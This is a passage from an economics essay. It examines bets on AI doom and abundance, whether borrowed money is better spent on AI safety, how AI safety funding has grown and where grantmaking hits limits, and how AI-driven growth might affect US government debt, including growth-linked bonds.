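(The last column uses the earlier benchmark, with growth of 1 per cent.) Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to pay Grilo at about 50 per cent, so the bet was close to fair by his own estimate. Critics told him he could have borrowed the money for less. He replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because he had no steady income, despite his assets, and that the loans he could get against cryptocurrency cost about 10 per cent. He also wanted the publicity and thought the campaign needed the money immediately.

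Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Alice's case suggests he is wrong about someone who puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent. Even with $5 million to rearrange and no interest to pay, she gains only about 3 per cent. His argument is stronger against people who claim to be 90 per cent sure, although they would also need to find a lender.

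The lender in these bets has more reason to worry about default than about extinction. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60 per cent of what Colbourn would owe, because he might otherwise have earned about 5 per cent a year from shares. Colbourn found it hard to offer other people a guarantee for similar bets. He had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable, and a third party holding the money would have to be trustworthy for years.

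A guarantee can also defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn received €10,000 and set aside €20,000 to repay it, he would have €10,000 less to spend before the end of the world than if he had never made the bet. One of Jones's readers made a similar point in 2012: if people can borrow only as much as they own, they could spend what they own instead. The bet helps a pessimist who plans to repay out of future earnings, though a cautious lender may not accept that plan. It also helps one whose wealth is in something they cannot easily spend, such as a house, which the owner can keep living in while the lender holds it as security. But banks already offer loans secured on houses, as mortgages, at lower rates.

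The winner of a bet on abundance can collect, but by then the money may be worth little to them. Caplan's $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers both extremes. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky would win if, for example, world output quadrupled by the end of 2044. If his own spending quadrupled too and η is 1, the $5,000 would do him as much good as $1,250 does today.

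A larger bet followed in August 2026, on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. If a dollar is worth the same to MacAskill's side whether they win or lose, they break even at a 20 per cent chance of fast growth. If they would be twice as rich when they won, and η is 1, they need a 33 per cent chance. Someone who has borrowed expecting abundance might do better on Moll's side. They would collect if growth stayed ordinary and their debts were hard to repay, and would pay out only in a boom that had probably made them rich.

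## If money can lower the risk, is it better spent on safety?

In the case for borrowing before AI doom, the chance of extinction is fixed, so borrowers spend the loan on themselves. If money can lower that chance, they could instead spend it on AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at preventing such a catastrophe. Which use is better depends on how much the safety spending would lower the risk.

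### The same loan, spent two ways

Let d(x) be the probability of extinction when people spend x on safety. Each further unit lowers it by less than the one before, because people fund the most useful projects first. Let V be the wellbeing that people gain by surviving. A borrower who consumes one more unit gains its marginal utility, u′(c). If they spend the unit on safety, it lowers the probability of extinction by −d′(x), where the minus sign turns a fall into a positive number. Safety is the better use when:

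−d′(x) × V > u′(c)

The borrower owes the same amount however the loan is spent, so the interest rate affects whether to borrow but hardly affects what to spend the money on.

To put numbers on this, we need V in dollars. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which means a typical person would pay about $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. At that rate, spending $100 per American, or $34 billion in total, on safety does more good than spending it on consumption if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points.

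Suppose $34 billion would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, however large the risk is. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the money lowers it by 0.0001 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction needed to justify the spending. If the chance is 50 per cent, the money lowers it by 0.005 percentage points, five times the reduction needed. At 10 per cent, spending the money on safety is exactly as good as spending it on oneself. So people who think extinction is more likely have more reason to borrow, but also more reason to spend the loan on safety instead of on themselves. The exception is someone who thinks the risk is high because nothing can reduce it. For them, −d′(x) is close to zero, so they may as well spend the loan on themselves.

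These figures apply only if everybody pays together. If every American gave $1,000, each would get the protection that $340 billion buys. A person who gives $1,000 alone gets only the protection that $1,000 buys, and to be worthwhile on purely selfish grounds, the gift would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. A lone donor therefore has to care about other people for the gift to be worthwhile. A donor who valued every American's life as highly as their own would break even if $1,000 lowered the risk by about three in ten trillion.

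### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

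But $100,000 is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend depends on what the spending achieves, so Jones builds a model. In its main version, people spend part of their income on safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction:

d(x) = d₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−ax))

Here d₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and a measures how well the spending works. Jones sets d₀ at 1 per cent, φ at a half and curvature at 2. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes, so Jones tries other values too.

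| Assumption | Best spending, per cent of GDP a year | Risk that remains, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

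Better projects can justify a smaller budget. When spending a year's GDP removes 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because removing most of that risk takes less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These results leave out future generations. When Jones includes one the size of the present population, the best amount is at least 1 per cent in 84 per cent of the simulations. For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for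 Stanford's business school.

### Ten years of costs

Jones's yearly figures look too high by the paper's own accounting. In the main version, people would give up about 60 per cent of one year's income to remove all the removable risk. Spending 15.8 per cent of income a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of a year's income and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year's.

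Charging for all ten years cuts the best amount of safety spending to zero when the initial risk is 1 per cent, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival. The best amount is also zero in most of the simulations that limit the initial risk to 2 per cent. Spending is still worthwhile at higher risks.

| Initial risk over ten years | Best spending after the correction, per cent of GDP a year |
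|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 2.7 |
| 2.6% | 1 |
| 5% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 15.8 |

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Those estimates are not limited to the next ten years, but anyone who expects that much risk within the decade can still justify spending 8 to 16 per cent of GDP a year on safety. Jones's broad conclusion therefore holds for people who fear AI doom enough to borrow because of it, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and counts only people alive today, unless they think safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

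### The price of removing all the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also conclude that the world spends far too little on safety. (P(doom) is a popular name for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) They calculate how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to make AI completely safe. If safe AI would bring growth of 30 per cent a year, time preference is 3 per cent and η is 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

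That is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30 per cent a year multiplies eightfold in about seven years. The planner would in effect be accepting a seven-year delay in getting rich. The figure is not a budget for an economy that AI has yet to transform.

Even if the risks were much smaller, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would still give up about 25 per cent of consumption. The figure stays above 10 per cent for every growth rate and time preference that Growiec and Prettner try. They keep η at 1 for these estimates because a planner with a higher η would either refuse to build such AI or give up nearly everything to make it safe.

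Unlike Jones, they don't model how well safety spending works. Their figures measure how much is at stake, and a planner willing to pay a quarter of consumption for complete safety might find that nobody can supply it. They call the underinvestment "colossal" partly because safety spending was only about $50 million in 2020 and about 400 people were working on the problem in 2022.

Those numbers are now well out of date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders whose giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The list counts some money twice and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Even so, $310 billion is about 170 times the 2026 total.

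### Paying for safety

Deciding to spend on safety is separate from deciding to borrow for it. The people in Jones's model pay for safety out of current income, so the model shows how much to spend but gives no reason to borrow. Jones raises the possibility of funding safety research by taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Such a tax would also make AI more expensive to develop, which might delay both the danger and the abundance. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) suggested more public funding, which a government could provide by cutting other programmes.

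Borrowing for a project, however good, makes sense only if the borrower's break-even rate is above the rate on offer. If it isn't, a good project is still worth funding, but from taxes or savings.

The case for borrowing also depends on the size of the safety budget. With η at 2, giving up 1 per cent of their consumption makes people value an extra unit about 2 per cent more, while giving up 15.8 per cent makes them value it 41 per cent more. A government could therefore fund a small safety programme from taxes with little extra hardship, but it would have a better reason to spread the cost of a very large one over richer years.

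However, the world as a whole can't borrow researchers or computer chips from the future. If more of them work on safety this year, fewer are available for other work, whoever eventually pays. A loan means that lenders, instead of taxpayers, give up consumption or other investments now. (Whether later taxpayers should pay for protection they did not choose is a question of fairness.)

Successful safety work also raises the expected cost of debt for people who borrowed to consume, because they are more likely to be alive to repay it. The borrower in the earlier example of a twenty-year loan saw a 20 per cent chance of extinction and broke even at an interest rate of 6.0 per cent. Suppose safety spending halves that chance, and ordinary growth and abundance both become more likely in proportion. The chance of surviving to repay rises from 80 to 90 per cent, which adds an eighth to the expected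 cost of repayment and lowers the break-even rate to 5.4 per cent. A holiday loan at 5.7 per cent, which was worth taking before the spending, would then cost more than it was worth to the borrower.

The borrower should still want the safety work to succeed. If they owe $50,000, raising their chance of survival by ten percentage points adds $5,000 to their expected repayment. If a life is worth $10 million, the same increase is worth $1 million to them.

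### Is there enough to fund?

Critics doubt that more money would buy much safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, claims that funding is too low by a factor of more than a thousand. One commenter asked how much risk reduction a dollar was supposed to buy, and thought $100 billion a year might do more harm than good because many people in the field already accuse each other of making the risk worse.

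Recent grants suggest that funders have not already paid for all the good projects, at least at the present scale. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and related training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its September post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, according to Manifund.

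These figures show that funders can find projects to support, but not how much risk the money removed. The funders who choose the projects are also the main judges of whether they were good. A project can do some good and still be a poor use of a loan. Coefficient Giving says it still expects to reject many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

A more serious limit is the number of people who can choose and run projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. A commenter objected that five organisations, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo, could each use another $10 million right away.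 A reply said that some of this spending might fall below Coefficient's standard, while other groups were waiting for staff to assess them.

Both sides could be right, since it is often easier for an existing group to absorb another grant than for someone to start a new group. Many of the projects Coefficient wants don't exist yet, and *Project Tailwind* (2026), its call for founders, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Filling these gaps takes founders as well as money. Even if funding kept tripling every year, as it roughly did in 2026, it would take nearly five years to reach 1 per cent of US GDP, or about $310 billion. A government that borrowed that sum for safety tomorrow would probably waste much of it.

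Spending on safety might also speed up AI, an objection that grantmakers can't answer by hiring more staff. Research that makes AI systems more reliable can also make them more useful, and a safety group can grow into a competing AI developer. One commenter on the recruitment post said that Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI, now a leading AI developer, "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

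Suppose a grant has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it achieves only a fifth of what it would if it were certain to help. In Jones's main version, the best amount to spend falls to zero if safety spending is five times less effective, even before the correction for ten years of costs.

Funders disagree about which grants would help. In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefits and harms was disputed. For comparison, the main round recommended 115 grants. Some of the work Tallinn favours, such as off-switches and speed limits for AI, is much less likely to speed up AI. The danger is a reason to choose projects carefully and to distrust any estimate that treats all safety spending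 as equally useful.

### Borrowing before the donations arrive

Safety donors may have a better reason to borrow than most people, because their field expects to have much more money later. The seven founders of Anthropic, an AI company that listed its shares in November 2026, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees also plan to give, but can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, but if safety groups receive even a modest share, the best projects may be fully funded in two years, and an extra dollar will do less good than it does now.

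This is consumption smoothing applied to a charitable cause. Coefficient Giving makes the related point that money received today is worth more than money received in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If a dollar now does twice as much good as a dollar in two years, a donor could pay interest of up to about 35 per cent a year and still do more good by borrowing. But the donor gains nothing if the borrowed money sits in an account because nobody has time to assess applications. A loan is most useful for a group that funders have already assessed and that could hire immediately.

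The donor also takes on the risk that the expected wealth never arrives. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. A donor who borrowed half the value of their shares before an 80 per cent fall would owe two and a half times what the shares were still worth. Another person suggested that safety funding would matter much less if AI stalled. The donor would still have to repay the loan.

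## Can a government count on AI growth to repay its debt?

Like a donor who borrows against shares, a government that borrows against AI growth is gambling on wealth that may not arrive. But a government has more time than a person does, because when a bond falls due it can usually borrow again to pay it off, for as long as lenders trust it. It matters whether its debt grows faster than the economy it taxes, so economists watch the debt ratio, which is government debt divided by a year's GDP.

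### How growth changes the debt ratio

The ratio depends on the growth rate of GDP (g), the average interest rate on the debt (r) and the primary deficit, which is the yearly deficit before interest:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) + primary deficit as a share of GDP

If r and g are equal, the ratio rises each year by the primary deficit alone. Inflation raises both rates, so it makes little difference as long as both include it or both leave it out.

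The Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress and produces the standard US forecasts, projects that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036, while the primary deficit shrinks from 2.6 to 2.1 per cent (CBO 2026). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, reports that interest costs will rise from 3.2 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.6 per cent in 2036 (CRFB 2026).

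Suppose a similar country starts with debt of 100 per cent of GDP, a primary deficit of 2 per cent, and growth and interest both at 4 per cent, including inflation. AI then raises annual growth by one percentage point.

| | Debt after 10 years, per cent of GDP | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 120 | 160 |
| Growth one point higher, interest unchanged | 110 | 127 |
| Interest also one point higher, on all debt at once | 120 | 160 |
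| Interest one point higher, phased in over five years | 118 | 158 |
| The same, but half of spending does not rise with the extra growth | 113 | 118 |

If interest rates rise as much as growth, the gain disappears. A little of it remains in the fourth row because old bonds keep their old rates until the government refinances them. In the last row, the government collects 18 per cent of GDP in tax and spends 20 per cent, excluding interest. Half of that spending stays at the level it would have reached without AI, so that half falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent of GDP over thirty years. Most of the lasting improvement therefore comes from spending that grows more slowly than GDP.

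A much more detailed calculation gives a similar result. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from CBO's forecast that debt will reach 175 per cent of GDP in 2056. It adds half a percentage point to annual growth in total factor productivity, which measures how much businesses produce from given amounts of labour and capital. This lowers projected debt in 2056 by 39 points, to 136 per cent. Lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of those points and higher revenue for 2. The other 7 are the benefit of a larger GDP minus the cost of higher interest on existing debt.

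Spending grows more slowly than GDP partly because Social Security benefits follow prices, not wages, after a person retires. Under CBO's methods, many other programmes also shrink relative to GDP for a while. Dynan and colleagues suspect some of this saving is illusory, because Congress has kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If retirees and government departments demand their usual share of a richer economy, the ratio will improve by much less than 39 points.

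CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if rates did not rise at all, debt in 2056 would be another 12 points lower. Jessica Riedl's *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (2026) cites estimates from the IMF and Ernst and Young that AI will raise rates by 0.2 to 0.7 points. In the example above, a rise of 0.4 points on all debt would leave the ratio at 114 per cent after ten years. In the standard model of saving, if curvature (η) is 2, an extra point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, and debt reaches 131 per cent, which is higher than with no boom.

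The productivity boost from AI is central to the Trump administration's demands for lower interest rates, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026), and Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, has adopted the argument. The Federal Reserve can lower short-term rates, but it has less control over what investors charge for a thirty-year loan.

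None of these forecasts describes AI abundance. With growth of 30 per cent a year, the benchmark used earlier gives a real interest rate of 31 per cent, so debt refinanced at that rate would grow slightly faster than the economy. Growth alone would shrink only the bonds sold earlier at low fixed rates, relative to GDP. The government could still repay everything easily if it could tax the boom and restrain its spending. If output rose twentyfold in ten years while public spending tripled, spending would fall from 20 to 3 per cent of GDP. With taxes still at 18 per cent, the surplus would pay off a debt as large as GDP in about seven years.

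A one-time jump in productivity would help much less than sustained faster growth. The Center for American Progress's *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To* compares AI with the internet, which sped up productivity growth in the 1990s. After about 2000, growth returned to its earlier rate, although businesses kept the internet and the higher output it brought. If AI raised GDP by 10 per cent once, a debt-to-GDP ratio of 100 per cent would fall to 91 per cent. With a primary deficit of 2 per cent of GDP and the interest rate on the debt equal to the economy's growth rate, the ratio would be back at 100 per cent in less than five years.

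### What forecasters expect in the United States

CBO assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. The White House budget office is far more hopeful about the economy. Under the president's 2027 budget, debt in 2036 would be 121 per cent of GDP on CBO's assumptions and 94 per cent on the administration's, according to the American Action Forum, a research group. That 27-point gap is larger than the increase in the debt-to-GDP ratio that CBO forecasts for the decade.

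The Budget Lab at Yale tested what would happen if productivity grew by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, up from 1.8 per cent over the past decade. That is roughly what economists and others expected in a recent survey. As Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports, debt in 2035 would be 100.3 per cent of GDP instead of 118 per cent, as long as everyone who wanted a job could find one. (Center for American Progress puts the same path at about 105 per cent.)

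The larger economy explains less than half of that improvement. Even if growth stayed 0.7 points higher until 2035, the extra GDP alone would lower the debt-to-GDP ratio only from 118 per cent to about 111. The rest depends on smaller deficits. In the Budget Lab's model, the yearly deficit falls to 3.7 per cent of GDP, compared with 6.2 per cent without the boom.

If AI pushes people out of work, the government will probably have to support them. If each person receives about $5,500 a year, the level of current unemployment benefits, debt reaches 108 per cent of GDP. If each receives about $42,000, as much as retirees do, it reaches 112 per cent. In both cases debt is lower than without AI, but it no longer stabilises. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, says in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) that AI is unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money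 tree".

In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled a larger boom, which they describe as a once-in-a-generation productivity shock. If it resembled earlier booms, it would cut the 2036 deficit to about 2 per cent of GDP, and the government would run a surplus before interest. But they expect effects specific to AI to cancel between half and two-thirds of the gain.

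*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) lists ways AI could strain the budget. In the more disruptive scenarios, better medicine adds 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, and 6 million fewer people work. An AI arms race raises defence spending by more than $350 billion over the decade. Interest costs are about $60 billion higher in 2036. A shift of income from wages to profits also lowers the average tax rate.

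AI's effect on health and retirement costs is especially uncertain. In an earlier paper, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) found that AI's effect on programmes for old people could raise the 2044 deficit by 1.63 per cent of GDP or lower it by 0.82 per cent, depending on how AI changes lifespans and the price and use of health care. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that interest and health costs would widen the overall deficit even if productivity growth rose to 2.7 per cent. That is more pessimistic than the Yale or Brookings results, where offsets reduce the gain without reversing it.

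Riedl estimates that a boom like that of the late 1990s, with productivity growth one percentage point higher, would bring in an extra $834 billion of tax in 2036. Small savings elsewhere might lift the total to a little over $1 trillion, but support for displaced workers would cost about $250 billion and higher interest rates about $240 billion. After some interest savings from the smaller deficit, the net gain would be about $600 billion, compared with a deficit of $4.4 trillion.

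| Forecast | Growth assumed | Effect on the budget | What offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | AI adds 0.1 points a year to productivity growth | Debt of 120% of GDP in 2036 | Ageing population, rising interest costs |
| Budget Lab at Yale, from Axios | Productivity grows 2.5% a year | Debt of 100% of GDP in 2035, not 118% | Help for displaced workers lifts it to 108% or 112% |
| Harris and colleagues | Once-in-a-generation productivity boom | Deficit of about 2% of GDP in 2036 | Half to two-thirds of the gain lost |
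| Riedl | Productivity growth one point higher | Over $1 trillion gained in 2036 | About $490 billion for workers and interest |
| Dynan and colleagues | Productivity growth half a point higher for 30 years | Debt of 136% of GDP in 2056, not 175% | Higher interest rates, already included |

The forecasters disagree about interest. CBO projects federal debt of about $56 trillion in 2036, so each extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost about $560 billion a year. The Brookings figure of $60 billion equals about a tenth of a point, while Riedl assumes 0.4 points for what is probably a smaller boom. Part of the gap may be because a boom also reduces borrowing.

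The optimists and pessimists also use different tests of success. Riedl quotes Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, as saying that "the budget may balance without us doing anything because there's so much growth". She replies that balance would require productivity growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent now, and that such a boom would probably bring a costly universal basic income. But a government can keep its debt ratio stable without balancing its budget. The Center for American Progress estimates that stabilising the ratio would require cutting the primary deficit by 2.6 per cent of GDP. Riedl's $600 billion is about 1.3 per cent of GDP in 2036, or half the required cut. By this test, AI helps much more than her comparison with the full deficit suggests, though still not enough.

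Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the debate focuses too much on revenue. In *An AI Tax Boom Could Curtail America's Debt. But Not Solve It*, a response to a New York Times article, Boccia (2026) blames the debt on health care and Social Security and warns that AI could increase spending on both. Initial Social Security benefits rise with wages, so faster productivity growth soon raises payments to new retirees. She wants Congress to slow spending in both areas instead of looking for new ways to tax AI. The Center for American Progress, on the left, blames tax cuts and would reverse many of those that favour the wealthy. Both agree that Congress should not wait for AI to solve the problem.

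Growth could also disappoint. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, an older set of projections, projected debt in 2053 at 137 per cent of GDP if productivity grew half a percentage point faster than expected and 228 per cent if it grew half a point slower. A government that had already spent the expected proceeds of a boom would be even worse off.

### Growth that the state cannot tax

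In the United States, a dollar of profit usually brings in less tax than a dollar of wages. The top federal rate on wages is 37 per cent, while companies pay 21 per cent and investors pay at most 23.8 per cent on long-term gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Much of the country's capital belongs to pension accounts and charitable endowments, which pay little or no tax. Individual income tax and payroll taxes supply 82 per cent of federal revenue in 2026, and corporate income tax only 7 per cent, according to CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

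The Budget Lab at Yale estimated in July that if GDP grew by 3.3 per cent a year but workers received a falling share of it, federal revenue in 2030 would be only $216 billion higher, about a tenth of that year's expected deficit.

The tax rate on the extra income makes a much larger difference to debt over a longer period. In their most extreme scenario, Dynan and colleagues add one percentage point to productivity growth but give all the extra income to the owners of capital among the richest fifth of Americans. They estimate that the government would collect about 15 per cent of it. Generous deductions often reduce the rate on new investments to about 10 per cent, while existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28 per cent, and some owners evade tax. If the richest fifth instead received the extra income as the usual mixture of wages and profits, the rate would be 25.9 per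 cent. After thirty years, the debt ratio is 49 points lower in the first case than it would be without the extra growth, and 94 points lower in the second. Growth is the same in both cases, but the debt ratio ends up below today's level only in the second.

Congress could change the tax system, and a boom that put many people out of work might push it to do so. Higher taxes on capital would raise more money but discourage some investment, and owners can move capital abroad. A consumption tax would reach AI fortunes when their owners spent them, even if Congress passed it only after the profits had appeared. But if Congress waits, people who have become very rich may be able to block the change.

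The government could also own part of the AI economy. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the shares in the largest AI companies. Riedl objects that shares bring the Treasury no cash until the companies pay dividends or the government sells them, and that taking them would deter investors. Dynan and colleagues discuss a fund that buys shares gradually. If the government borrows to buy them, it makes a leveraged bet that the shares will return more than its bonds cost. If AI fell short, the government would still own the shares, whereas it would have no such asset if it had borrowed to cut taxes.

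### When a country borrows from itself

A household that borrows at a low fixed rate and then becomes rich gains at its lender's expense. A country cannot gain this way when the lenders are its own citizens. If the government owes Americans 150 in twenty years, it will tax some Americans 150 and pay it to others alive at the same time. The payment may be unfair, and high taxes may discourage work and investment, but goods produced in that year cannot supply what people consumed when the loan was spent.

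Government borrowing hurts future generations mainly by displacing private investment. If savers buy government bonds instead of financing factories or data centres, and the government spends the money on consumption, the country ends up with less capital and lower wages. If foreigners lend the money, investment at home can continue, but future Americans must send interest or profits abroad.

CBO has estimated this loss. According to the Center for American Progress, CBO's 2025 projections show income per person rising by 47 per cent between 2025 and 2055 if debt keeps growing, and by 52 per cent if the debt ratio stabilises. Growing debt would leave the average person about $4,600 a year poorer in 2055 than a stable debt ratio would, though still much richer than people are today. Income here means gross national product, which subtracts income paid to foreigners. Borrowing for research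 or infrastructure can instead raise future incomes if it adds more to later output than it costs.

AI abundance reduces the burden of a fixed debt, but not the burden of losing the investment that the borrowing displaces. Suppose the government borrows 100 from its citizens for ten years at a real rate of 2 per cent, and all of it is spent on consumption. If growth of 30 per cent a year makes everyone twenty times richer by the end, taxpayers will hardly notice repaying 122. But if the 100 had gone into investments earning 31 per cent, the return in the benchmark, it would have become about 2,200. With η at 1, losing 2,200 hurts people who are twenty times richer as much as losing 110 would hurt them today. Discounted over ten years at a time preference rate of 1 per cent, that is equivalent to losing 100 now.

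The country as a whole therefore breaks even, because what taxpayers gain from the cheap loan, domestic bondholders lose by accepting a return of 2 per cent. If foreigners had bought the bonds at that rate, they would have borne the loss and the country would have gained. A government that profits from knowing more about AI than its lenders do makes that profit at the expense of foreigners or of its own savers and pension funds.

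Expected growth can still justify more consumption today, even if that means less investment. Dynan and colleagues imagine a planner who might reduce national saving so that people today share in future gains. But households that expect to be richer may already be saving less, and higher returns could make it worthwhile to save more. The country might also have been saving too much or too little before AI. Dynan and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot use this kind of analysis to determine whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

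Governments also differ from households because they borrow enough to affect the interest rate. CBO assumes that each percentage-point increase in the debt-to-GDP ratio raises long-term rates by 0.02 percentage points, so a 20-point increase would raise them by 0.4 percentage points. Higher rates then increase the deficit, which adds to the debt.

The United States borrows in dollars, which it can always create, so it can avoid outright default unless Congress refuses to authorise payment. But it can't stop lenders from demanding higher rates, and creating money to pay them would risk inflation. The Center for American Progress calculates that stabilising the debt quickly after such a shock would mean raising taxes by about 15 per cent or cutting programmes by 13 per cent. The tax rises or cuts would probably come when households could least afford them. Extinction would cancel all debts,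 public and private, but until then the government would have to keep refinancing, at very high rates if lenders also came to fear doom.

### Bonds that pay more when GDP rises

A government that is unsure about AI could sell bonds whose payments rise and fall with GDP. These are a form of state-contingent debt, which is debt whose repayment depends on what happens. The economist Robert Shiller has proposed bonds that would each pay a tiny fixed fraction of GDP every year, so buyers would own something like a share in the economy.

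Suppose GDP is 100 today and the government owes 100. It can borrow for ten years at a fixed real rate of 2 per cent, or sell bonds on which the amount owed grows as fast as GDP. For simplicity, it pays everything at the end.

| Ten years later | GDP | Owed on fixed-rate bonds | Owed on growth-linked bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 90 | 122, or 136% of GDP | 90, or 100% of GDP |
| Ordinary growth of 2% a year | 122 | 122, or 100% of GDP | 122, or 100% of GDP |
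| AI abundance, 30% a year | 2,009 | 122, or 6% of GDP | 2,009, or 100% of GDP |

In a slump, growth-linked bonds save the government more than a third of a year's GDP, just when raising taxes would be most painful. Under abundance, they cost it nearly all the gain from borrowing early, because with η at 1, paying 2,009 in the abundant economy hurts as much as paying 100 today. Growth-linked bonds therefore suit a government that fears it is borrowing too much. A government that is confident of abundance, and thinks its lenders are less so, is better off with fixed-rate bonds.

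A cap would let the government keep most of both benefits. Suppose the amount owed follows GDP down without limit but can rise by no more than 4 per cent a year. Under abundance the government would owe 149, or about 7 per cent of GDP, and in a slump it would still owe 90. Lenders would want compensation for giving up the gains from a boom. They might ask for little if they thought abundance very unlikely, but they would ask for a lot if they took it seriously.

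Investors would probably demand a premium even without a cap. Growth-linked bonds pay least in a slump, when many investors have also lost income elsewhere. Buyers would also want compensation because the first issues would be hard to value and resell. In the example, a premium of 1 percentage point a year raises the amount owed to about 111 per cent of GDP in every row. Compared with fixed-rate bonds, the government would then pay more if growth was ordinary and save about 25 per cent of GDP in a slump. With a premium above about 3 points, growth-linked bonds would cost more even in the slump.

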